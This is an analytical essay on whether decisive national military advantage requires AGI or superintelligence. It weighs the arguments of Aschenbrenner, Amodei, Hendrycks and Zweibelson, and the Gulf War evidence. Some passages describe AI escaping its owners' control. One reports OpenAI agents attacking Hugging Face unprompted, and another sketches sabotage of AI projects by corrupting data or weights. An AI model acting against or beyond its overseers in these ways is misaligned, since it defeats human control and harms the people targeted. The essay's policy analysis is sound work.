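# Strategic arguments that decisive national advantage requires artificial general intelligence

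## What "decisive advantage" and "general AI" mean in national-security writing

Some writers on national security expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give one state a lead so large that its rivals could no longer defend themselves. They disagree about whether a state could win such a lead with specialized AI, which does one job at a time, or only with general AI, which could do research and make strategy in every field. The answer affects what a government funds and which of a rival's projects it fears. If only general AI can be decisive, the companies that train the largest models matter more than any shipyard or drone factory. If specialized systems can be decisive too, the danger lies in hundreds of ordinary weapons programs. If neither can, the state that adopts AI most widely may be only the strongest of several.

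Officials and executives talked of an "AI race" for years, usually without making clear whether they meant more than economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, says a bolder idea arose in 2024, that the winner could dominate the world. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI at human level in every area. Policy did not follow at once, and a month later Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominant view in American politics still favored a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from racing to a single system.

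Much of the disagreement comes from two loosely defined terms. "Decisive" can mean anything from winning a war easily to ruling the world, and "general AI" covers systems with very different capabilities.

### Four kinds of system

The hunt for submarines is a convenient place to see the differences, partly because submarines carry the nuclear weapons that are hardest to destroy.

A narrow or specialized system handles one task or a small family of tasks. For example, engineers train a sonar classifier on recordings until it can pick out the sound of a submarine from ocean noise, but it can do nothing else. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out the actions itself. Software that sailed an uncrewed vessel on a month's patrol, followed a contact and decided when to break off would be an agent. The term describes how a system operates, not how many tasks it can do,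 so this agent might be useless for anything except patrolling.

AGI matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how wide. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. A navy with an AGI could have it train the sonar classifier, plan the patrols and draft the budget request, then move it to an unrelated problem in air defense. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence might devise ways of detecting submarines that no naval laboratory has thought of.

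Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose, in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade at that pace would bring a century of progress at the earlier rate. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service life. This hypothetical example does not specify how capable the AI would have to be, which is what the rest of the field argues about.

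Narrow does not mean weak. AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2016, was a narrow system. Pruet and colleagues draw a sweeping lesson from that period: deep learning will solve any problem on which engineers can measure success, provided they have enough computing power and data. If that holds for locating submarines or mobile missile launchers, a capability of great strategic weight could come from a system with no general intelligence at all. (Data may be the sticking point. Nobody has a large labeled collection of an adversary's quietest submarines.)

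The same paper classifies image recognition and the late phase of targeting as narrow, and systems that plan, reason and coordinate as general. It also notes that the boundary is blurring because general models are taking over specialized functions. A navy might one day use a general model only to read sonar. If a system confined to sonar would have done as well, the navy's success is not evidence that it needed a general one.

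The boldest claims are about superintelligence, although the public debate, including the commission's recommendation, is usually about AGI. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. They point out that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading the technology through its economy, in which case the first state to build it would not necessarily benefit most.

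### How much advantage counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the most demanding standard. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to bring its holder "complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. On that reading, a state that could annihilate all others but could not stop them from annihilating it in return would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

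Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two tiers of advantage. A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will, whereas "subnuclear dominance" lets a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, writes of a "decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 of "robust military superiority". This superiority was part of a plan in which, according to the commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would outmatch autocracies in arms and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

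The standards line up as follows when the loser has nuclear weapons.

| Standard | Could the rival still retaliate? | What the winner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not effectively | Rule the rival along with everyone else, and perhaps keep that position against later challengers |
| Strategic monopoly | No | Impose its own terms on the rival |
| Decisive military advantage, in Aschenbrenner's strongest version | Probably not | Destroy the rival's nuclear forces first and then its other forces, without heavy casualties |
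| Subnuclear dominance | Yes | Prevail below the nuclear threshold, for instance by wrecking infrastructure or winning a regional war |
| Robust military superiority | Not specified | Outmatch and contain the rival |

The rows for strategic monopoly and Aschenbrenner's version are similar, and their order reflects a difference in emphasis. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a political condition, complete control over a rival's fate, while Aschenbrenner describes a military operation. A state could win a war without serious losses and still lack the power to govern the loser afterwards.

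Aschenbrenner also uses his phrase for something weaker. His main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the army of Iraq, a state without nuclear weapons, in a hundred-hour ground war. He goes further when he judges it "likely" that superintelligence would allow a state to eliminate a nuclear deterrent preemptively. A reader who accepts the comparison with Iraq but rejects this further step is left with a claim of military dominance below the nuclear level. Katzke and Futerman would not call that decisive. For them the term requires both a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and the power to undermine a credible threat of nuclear retaliation.

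Amodei's wording has become stronger over time. In 2024 he hoped that democratic superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991". The losing side in the Cold War still had its nuclear warheads in 1991, so the phrase is compatible with a rival keeping its deterrent. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was no longer sure that the deterrent would hold. He wrote that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He acknowledged that none of this may be feasible, but argued that the stakes are too high to rely on that.

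He also raises a possibility that the table does not capture, which is that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any single moment when a nuclear response would seem appropriate. The Marine Corps University Press article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar "phantasmal war", in which AGI breaks up a society's cohesion and its shared sense of reality. In both cases, a country could be defeated with its nuclear arsenal intact because it never found an occasion to use it. Neither text establishes whether propaganda can do this.

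Mateusz treats Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's phrases as equivalents of Bostrom's, because both men want AI to secure the future dominance of American values. This fairly describes their hopes, but it passes over the large gap between being much stronger than an opponent and being able to dominate it. Mateusz's own examples show this gap. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his account it failed in all three to install or preserve the government it wanted. He therefore allows for advantages that stop short of domination, such as enough strength to win a war against China and its partners with sizable losses, or just a stronger negotiating position. He complains that most of those who urge a race do not explain what the United States would do with such a partial lead.

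### Enough, or the only way?

The sentence "general AI gives decisive advantage" can mean two things. The sufficiency claim is that a state with general AI could win, by one of the standards above, against rivals without it. The necessity claim is that no state could do this without general AI, however many excellent specialized systems it combined.

Most of the texts argue that general AI would be sufficient for a decisive advantage and leave readers to infer that it is necessary. Aschenbrenner says explicitly that superintelligence would be decisive, because it would compress decades of military research into a few years. He addresses necessity only by contrasting superintelligence with technologies such as stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles. These matter a great deal, he writes, but a state that falls behind in one or two of them can compensate with strengths elsewhere, which it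 could not do if it fell behind in superintelligence. His own Gulf War example, however, shows that a wide enough lead in specialized weapons can decide a conventional war. The coalition won with guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and better tank sights, which he presents as a lead of 20 to 30 years, and none of these needed general AI. Iraq was much weaker than the coalition, so the example is only weak evidence about a war between great powers. In his argument, general AI is the means of gaining such a lead over a peer.

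*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists possible "superweapons": a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, advanced drones, sensors that make the ocean transparent, software that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, a missile shield, and a "fog of war machine" that generates deceptions. Several of these look like narrow systems. A missile shield, for example, only has to track and hit missiles. The paper does not specify which items only a superintelligence could invent, but it does describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation. This suggests that the most defensible argument for needing general AI is that narrow systems might do the fighting, but only general AI could design enough of them, fast enough, to get ahead of a rival that is also trying. That argument depends on how fast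 human engineers could design such systems with specialized tools, and on how quickly rivals could copy them.

Amodei comes closest to saying outright that powerful AI is necessary for decisive advantage. To the objection that drones can counter drones and that cyberdefense will improve along with cyberattack, he replies that such defenses "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI". But this claim is about defending against an opponent that already has powerful AI. It does not rule out one state gaining a decisive lead over another when neither has it. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to be the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a state three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He is emphatic that AI would be sufficient for decisive advantage, but he does not call it the only source of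 such power.

Other authors make weaker claims. Pruet and colleagues write that general models "may" have the greatest potential to transform security, which still leaves room for specialized models to have a great deal. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI, though they do not extend the point to weapons. Mateusz divides the argument for racing into four theses: an AI that would give a superpower decisive strategic advantage is possible; it would be good for the United States to have that advantage first; the United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment; and trying to build it is the country's best option even after rivals react. He does not include the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI. An advocate of racing does not need that claim, because fear that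 a rival will be first to reach a sufficient technology is reason enough to race. The claim does matter when a government is deciding whether to move money from specialized military systems to general ones.

The claim that general AI is necessary for decisive advantage and the claim that it is sufficient can fail separately. If nuclear submarines stay hidden even from a superintelligence, and this is enough to preserve retaliation, then general AI is not sufficient by any standard that requires disarming the rival. The necessity claim still holds, but only trivially, because if nothing can bring a decisive advantage, nothing short of general AI can. If a specialized sensor network instead finds every submarine and gives its owner a disarming strike, general AI is not necessary, though it might still be sufficient. What drones and targeting software have achieved in recent wars therefore bears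 mainly on necessity, while friction in war and the survival of nuclear forces bear primarily on sufficiency. Poor performance by today's narrow systems does not show that a general system would succeed.

### When the definition does the work

An author can also define a term so that the conclusion follows from the definition. Amodei avoids the word AGI and defines "powerful AI" instead. In the definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It works alone for days or weeks and can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can cooperate. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

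Accepting this definition means accepting most of the claim that general AI is sufficient for decisive advantage, because a state that owned such a system would, by definition, have a weapons laboratory and a general staff that no human institution could match. The illustrations add only numbers. The January essay describes 50 million geniuses, while *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes 100 million and assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. The remaining dispute is over how fast factories, test ranges and armies can turn ideas into force, and whether one state would have the system to itself. Amodei acknowledges the first of these limits in the definition, noting that the response time of the physical world may hold the system back.

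A less demanding definition of AGI leads to a different conclusion. If AGI is software that can do most human tasks about as well as people do, a state that has it gains a large, cheap workforce, and much then depends on how well its companies and armed forces use that workforce. Two writers can therefore disagree about whether "AGI" would be decisive because they define the term differently, even if they agree about what each system they have in mind could do.

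The claim that decisive advantage requires general AI can also become true by definition. If an author calls any strategically formidable system general, no narrow system can ever be decisive, whatever it achieves in combat. Mateusz makes his definition explicit. He uses the label "DSA-AI" for whatever AI would deliver decisive strategic advantage, which leaves open what kind of system that would be, and he doubts that anyone can build it soon. Katzke and Futerman are also explicit that they assume a decisive military advantage without arguing for it, because they aim to show that the assumption makes a race dangerous for the racers.

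### Three doctrines, and a position outside them

Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements about advanced AI into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They expect the leader to then use its superior AI to develop new weapons and industrial capacity, and so become able to neutralize its opponents easily and at little risk. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about AI's speed and power, but they think the builder would lose control of it, to the ruin of humanity as a whole. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

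The classification clearly shows where people disagree. The dominance and extinction views differ over control, since a state can hold a decisive advantage only if it controls the machine that provides it. The disagreement between the dominance and replacement views is about how much AI will change. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between these views are not sharp and that many experts avoid committing to just one.

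None of the three doctrines includes the view that a specialized breakthrough, in submarine detection for instance, could give one state a decisive advantage even if superintelligence is decades away. Under the dominance doctrine, such an advantage comes from AI advanced enough to take over AI research, and under the replacement doctrine, AI will not bring one. The omitted view is the one that would refute the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI.

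### The main texts by date

- August 2023: Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that transformed armed forces over time.
- October 2023: Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison call in *Foreign Affairs* for arms control on AI.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence will be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.
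- October 2024: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority".
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a national program to acquire AGI.
- December 2024: *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.
- February 2025: Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation publish *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which counts sudden "wonder weapons" among the problems.
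- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
- April 2025: The scenario *AI 2027* traces how a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one.
- September 2025: *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* classifies expert views.
- January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered the next day, and questions whether nuclear deterrence would hold.
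- February 2026: OpenAI's *AI and International Security* sets out the technical uncertainties that keep the debate open.
- Mid-2026: Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls AI the likely dominant source of national power.

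## The case that superintelligence wins by speeding up military research

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would let a state win a war between great powers by speeding up its invention of weapons of every kind. He does not predict which weapon would be decisive, so his case is harder to answer than a claim about drones or missiles. A critic who shows that one invention would fail has not ruled out the others. Dario Amodei has made a version of this case for policymakers, and the military theorist Ben Zweibelson has made one for officers. All three are confident that superintelligence would be enough to win, but they say much less about whether a state could win without it.

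### From automated scientists to a thirty-year lead

Aschenbrenner wrote an essay rather than a proof, but his argument has five premises:

1. AI takes over AI research and produces superintelligence. Its owner then has billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones.
2. The owner sets them to work on military research, and they get through a century of advances in less than a decade.
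3. They also solve robotics. Robot factories multiply rapidly, so the owner can build the new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
4. One state gets there a year or more before its rival.
5. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can decide a war, as it did in Iraq in 1991.

He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

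Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in a decade, or ten years of progress per calendar year. He doesn't make the calculation himself, but at that rate a state two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced than its rival's, which is the gap he sees in the 1991 Gulf War. A state one year ahead would have a gap of only about ten years, and he gives no example of a war decided by so small a gap. If research sped up half as much as he expects, a state would need to be four to six years ahead to gain the same 20 or 30 years. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones.

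Aschenbrenner illustrates this speed by imagining the military advances of the twentieth century arriving much faster. An army with horses, rifles and trenches acquires modern tanks within a couple of years. A couple of years later it has supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, followed by stealth and precision strike. Historically, each of these steps required not only ideas but also factories, fuel, test ranges and trained crews, which Aschenbrenner relies on robots to supply.

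This raises a problem of timing, because the lead that he calls decisive lasts only one to three years. He finds it plausible that the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and he expects it to dwarf its rivals "within at most a decade". But at 30 percent a year, an economy grows by about 70 percent in two years, which would not by itself produce billions of drones. His best answer would be that the robot industry can grow far faster than the rest of the economy, and that a government could direct most of that industry's output to the military. This may be right, but it depends on manufacturing as well as research.

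Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much the "many frictions" would slow progress. But he argues that the leader does not need godlike inventions, since the coalition's technology in the 1991 Gulf War was overwhelming without being "godlike or unfathomable". This is the strongest feature of the argument, because the leader could win a war with much less than the century of progress Aschenbrenner predicts.

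He also thinks it plausible that a lead of only months would suffice if AI improves quickly enough. The leading country would use its first superintelligences directly, before spreading them through its economy, for instance to hack the enemy's forces, threaten enemy leaders with small drone swarms or design biological weapons. Decades of accumulated research and robot factories matter little in this version, so the Gulf War does not support it.

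### Why a rival could offset stealth but not superintelligence

A country that falls behind in hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and maneuver in flight, is worse off but can compensate by scattering its aircraft over more airfields, hardening its command posts, or buying more cheap missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country facing a rival with superintelligence would have no way to compensate, because the rival would also be ahead in air defense, hardened construction and the mass production of cheap missiles. Each countermeasure would take the slower country years to develop, and by then the rival would have advanced further.

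This is a good reason to think that breadth matters. It is a weaker reason to think that only general AI can be decisive, partly because of a comparison that Aschenbrenner makes himself. He writes that the advantage from superintelligence is "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The atomic bomb was a single technology, and in 1945 Japan, already close to defeat, had no strength elsewhere with which to offset it. So at least one specialized invention has given its owner an advantage of the kind that he denies to stealth and hypersonic missiles. (Even that case has limits. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and could not use it to push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.)

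He also doesn't ask what would happen if human engineers, working with good specialized software, pulled ahead in fifteen or twenty fields at once. The coalition had done something like that by 1991, without the software. His more recent example, Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, was another success for specialized systems: Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 percent of roughly 300 drones and missiles. He claims that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance", but he never states that decisive advantage requires it.

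### What the Gulf War can and cannot support

According to the figures Aschenbrenner cites, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to entrench, and attackers would normally want three or even five times the manpower of an entrenched defender. Yet the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The 100 hours leave out more than five weeks of earlier bombing, but the bombing also depended on the coalition's technology, so the omission does not weaken his case much.

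A more serious objection is that technology may not explain the result by itself. The defense analyst Stephen Biddle argued this in "Victory Misunderstood", a 1996 article in *International Security*. Biddle agreed that the outcome was extraordinary. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War. But he did not think superior weapons could account for this, because coalition units with older equipment also had very light losses. Some of the Marines fought in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960, and in thinly armored vehicles.

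Biddle also did not think that the Iraqis had simply refused to fight. Some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood their ground, and the coalition destroyed them anyway. Much of his evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment ran into a Guard brigade in the desert. The brigade had made elementary mistakes. Its crews had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed the gunners where to aim. The brigade also failed to post proper lookouts in front of its main position, so the attack surprised many crews.

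Biddle argues that American technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. Thermal sights let American gunners see through blowing sand, but they were so deadly because the Iraqi tanks stood above ground with unprepared crews. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose steeply when the Iraqis avoided their errors, and also rose when the Americans lost their technical advantages. On this account, advanced weapons are much more effective against an incompetent enemy than a competent one.

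If Biddle is right, the Gulf War shows only that a lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive against an army that did not know how to dig in. Planners in Washington and Beijing have to assume that the other side's soldiers know how, so they cannot use the war to predict what the same lead would achieve.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the technological gap may become much larger than it was in 1991. A well-dug position helps against a better tank sight, but neither digging in nor good training would have done much for a cavalry regiment of 1914 facing the air force of 1991. If superintelligence delivers close to a century of progress, the loser's skill may stop mattering. He could also reply that superintelligence would provide skill as well as weapons, because it could plan operations, train crews and spot an enemy's mistakes. Its owner would then have both of the advantages that Biddle says the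 coalition had.

The reply about skill applies to the weaker side too. A rival a year or two behind would have capable AI of its own, which could tell tank crews to dig in and post lookouts without being superintelligent. The reply about the size of the gap is a good one, but anyone who relies on it is predicting a lead far larger than the coalition had in the Gulf War. Support for that prediction has to come from the claims about research speed and robot factories, not from the war itself.

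### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei, who runs one of the companies trying to build such systems, largely shares Aschenbrenner's view of what the systems could do in war, but he has thought more about who should own them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he called his proposed alliance of democracies an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark reported in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation used the same word, while others privately preferred "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it goes against American national security.

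*Machines of Loving Grace* also estimates that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into about a decade, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure for weapons, though Amodei had mainly biology and medicine in mind. He discusses war at greater length in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he assigns ten million AI "geniuses" to military strategy. This matters for Biddle's objection because the geniuses would give the leader better generals as well as better weapons.

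In the same essay, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". He rejects the common view of AI as a tool of trade policy, in which a country mainly aims to spread its own technology around the world. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to adversaries. They would also defend each other, with enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and secure computing for the whole group. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the entire world would.

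Aschenbrenner's argument works only if one side reaches superintelligence well ahead of the other. He doubts that the United States will keep its lead by default, because he expects China to make adequate chips, build power stations faster than America can, and steal what it needs from poorly guarded laboratories. Amodei's export controls are a way to create the lead that Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

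By September 2026, Amodei had become worried about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Aschenbrenner had predicted this and wanted the United States to get through it first, but Amodei took it as a reason to slow down. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress among democracies, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

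According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He wrote that if the Chinese projects pulled ahead and kept their AI under control, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Aschenbrenner had also proposed using a lead to improve safety, and suggested that a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment. Neither man dwells on the military advantage lost by slowing down, though by Aschenbrenner's own figures a six-month pause would give up about five years of the lead in weapons.

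Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI becomes military domination. A country with a better model still has to find the minerals for drones, run the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the war. He argues that domination depends on a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor repair. Amodei would presumably answer that millions of AI geniuses could work on drone manufacture, but he does not estimate how quickly they could expand production.

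Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei names loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead and raises domination only as a danger if China keeps control of its AI.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. This would slow the process that Aschenbrenner expects to lead to superintelligence. Amodei still thinks stopping altogether is neither viable nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first.

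His argument doesn't imply that only general AI can be decisive, and his example of domination, a drone swarm, even suggests that narrower AI could be. The swarm needs software that can fly, navigate and pick out targets, which engineers can build without general AI. General AI would matter for designing and producing the swarm faster than an opponent could respond.

### Zweibelson's warning to officers

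Zweibelson published *Strong Artificial Intelligence* with Marine Corps University Press in February 2026. He disputes a common belief among military theorists that new weapons change the character of war but never its nature. He uses "AGI" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant field, which most of the other authors would call superintelligence.

He explains the acceleration of research with doctoral dissertations. In his example, a model can write a dissertation in a month that is as good as a human student's. Its owner makes 1,000 copies and has 1,000 dissertations by the end of that month, some of which show how to improve the model. Before long the system is producing a million in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. The example conveys the scale well, but it is weaker for fields such as engineering and biology, where dissertations usually report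 experiments, because copying the model does not provide more laboratories.

His military illustration has a similar gap. He imagines Germany between the world wars suddenly receiving technology a century ahead, so that by 1938 it can invade Poland with stealth bombers and fighters comparable to the F-35. Germany would clearly win with such weapons, but it would have needed the alloys, electronics and pilots as well as the blueprints, and he skips over how it would get them. Aschenbrenner at least says that robots would do the building.

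Zweibelson also imagines 10,000 digital counterparts of Clausewitz and other great military thinkers, working in milliseconds while their opponents plan at human speed. If this were possible, it would strengthen the reply to Biddle, because the leader's advantage in skill would no longer depend on the enemy being as careless as the Iraqis were. One of his fictional scenarios, set in 2030, describes victory without a battle. China launches drone swarms toward Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 percent of the Taiwanese lose the wish to resist. The remaining 20 percent appear to be people who rarely use computers or certain social media. He offers no evidence that persuasion could work so quickly or on so many people.

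He is also more doubtful than Aschenbrenner that the winner would stay in charge. He writes that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could change its own purpose and turn on its owners. In his opening scenario, American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other and modern civilization with them. Even if all five of Aschenbrenner's premises are true, a state gains the advantage only if it can control the system. Aschenbrenner discusses this danger at length but treats it as a reason to want a longer lead.

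Zweibelson comes closest to saying that only general AI can give a state a decisive advantage. He writes that once a rival has won the race to AGI, there is "no other way to gain military parity", and that possibly no collection of nuclear or conventional weapons could deter the winner. If he is right, a state with excellent specialized systems could not catch up by building more of them. But his claim, like Amodei's about defenses, applies only after somebody has AGI, so it does not rule out one state gaining a decisive advantage with specialized systems before then. Zweibelson also draws heavily on Aschenbrenner, including for his view that a lead of three to six months might be too short and one or two years might be enough, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

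If Zweibelson is right that a state can never catch up once its rival has AGI, its best chance to act comes just before the rival can put the new system to use. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that some governments could see as justifying a nuclear first strike. Aschenbrenner expects a similar temptation to disable a rival's computing clusters before they produce weapons that leave everyone else permanently behind.

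## Deterrence by sabotage and the fear of an AI monopoly

A state that expected a rival's AI project to leave it helpless would have a strong reason to wreck the project first. Aschenbrenner and Zweibelson both mention this temptation, and Hendrycks and colleagues build a strategy on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because rivals have the motive and the means for sabotage, and they want governments to make it more stable.

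### Why rivals would attack a research project

The argument begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of designing the next generation of AIs. The authors imagine one AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and so has, on paper, the output of a million researchers. The authors don't need progress to speed up a million times, though. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, which leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips for experiments. (Whether a lead of a few months would really widen in this way is a separate dispute.)

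Rivals would be in danger whether or not the recursion went well. If the leading state kept control of its superintelligence, it could develop weapons that left everyone else at its mercy. If it lost control, the AI could threaten every country, including the leader's allies. Promises would not reassure rivals much. Replying to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not satisfy Russia.

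A rival could start by spying on the project, then have hackers or insiders quietly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems and power plants that datacenters depend on. It could then escalate to missile strikes on the datacenters themselves, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks would work for now, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

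The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project before anyone had used the AI against it. Hendrycks and Khoja say the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program is a closer comparison. It is more accurate, but it makes MAIM look less stable, because China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

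### Which superweapons would need superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state needs drones and AI in military command to stay competitive with its rivals, but that only an attempt to build superintelligence calls for sabotage, because superintelligence could give one state a monopoly. However, the paper also lists advanced drones as possible superweapons. The difference between these and ordinary military drones must be how far ahead of the enemy's defenses they are.

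The table below is a rough attempt to sort the listed weapons, by what each has to do, into those a specialized system could supply and those that might need a more general one.

| Possible superweapon | Could a specialized system supply it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure | Only in part: a specialized tool could attack one kind of equipment | Breaking into thousands of unfamiliar networks at once looks like work for capable agents |
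| Exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices | Probably: specialized simulations could help engineers design them | Physics, testing and delivery |
| Advanced drones | Yes, for navigation, target recognition and flying in swarms | Manufacturing and enemy countermeasures |
| Sensors that make the ocean transparent | Possibly: picking out a faint signal is a narrow task | Sensors, the physics of seawater and a lack of recordings |
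| Software that pinpoints mobile missile launchers | Probably: much of the work is recognizing objects in images | Satellite coverage, decoys and concealment |
| Missile shield | Yes, for tracking and interception | The number and cost of interceptors, and decoys |
| "Fog of war machine" that generates deceptions | Only in part: specialized software can fake images and signals | Fooling a whole command staff for weeks requires a good model of how its members think |

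By this standard, specialized software could plausibly run five of the seven. The main obstacles to those five are physical, and it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would overcome them. The cyberweapon and the deception machine are the most likely to need something more general, because both must handle situations their designers could not list in advance.

The list also mixes two levels of advantage. A country that lost its power grid to a cyberweapon would still have its missile submarines, so the cyberweapon alone would give the attacker only what the paper calls subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly requires weapons that undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as the ocean sensors, the launcher-finding software and the missile shield. These are among the narrowest items in the table.

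Hendrycks and Khoja could accept all this. They write that no particular superweapon matters as much as the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anybody else. This is a good reason to expect superintelligence to bring a broad lead, but human engineers might still solve one of the problems first.

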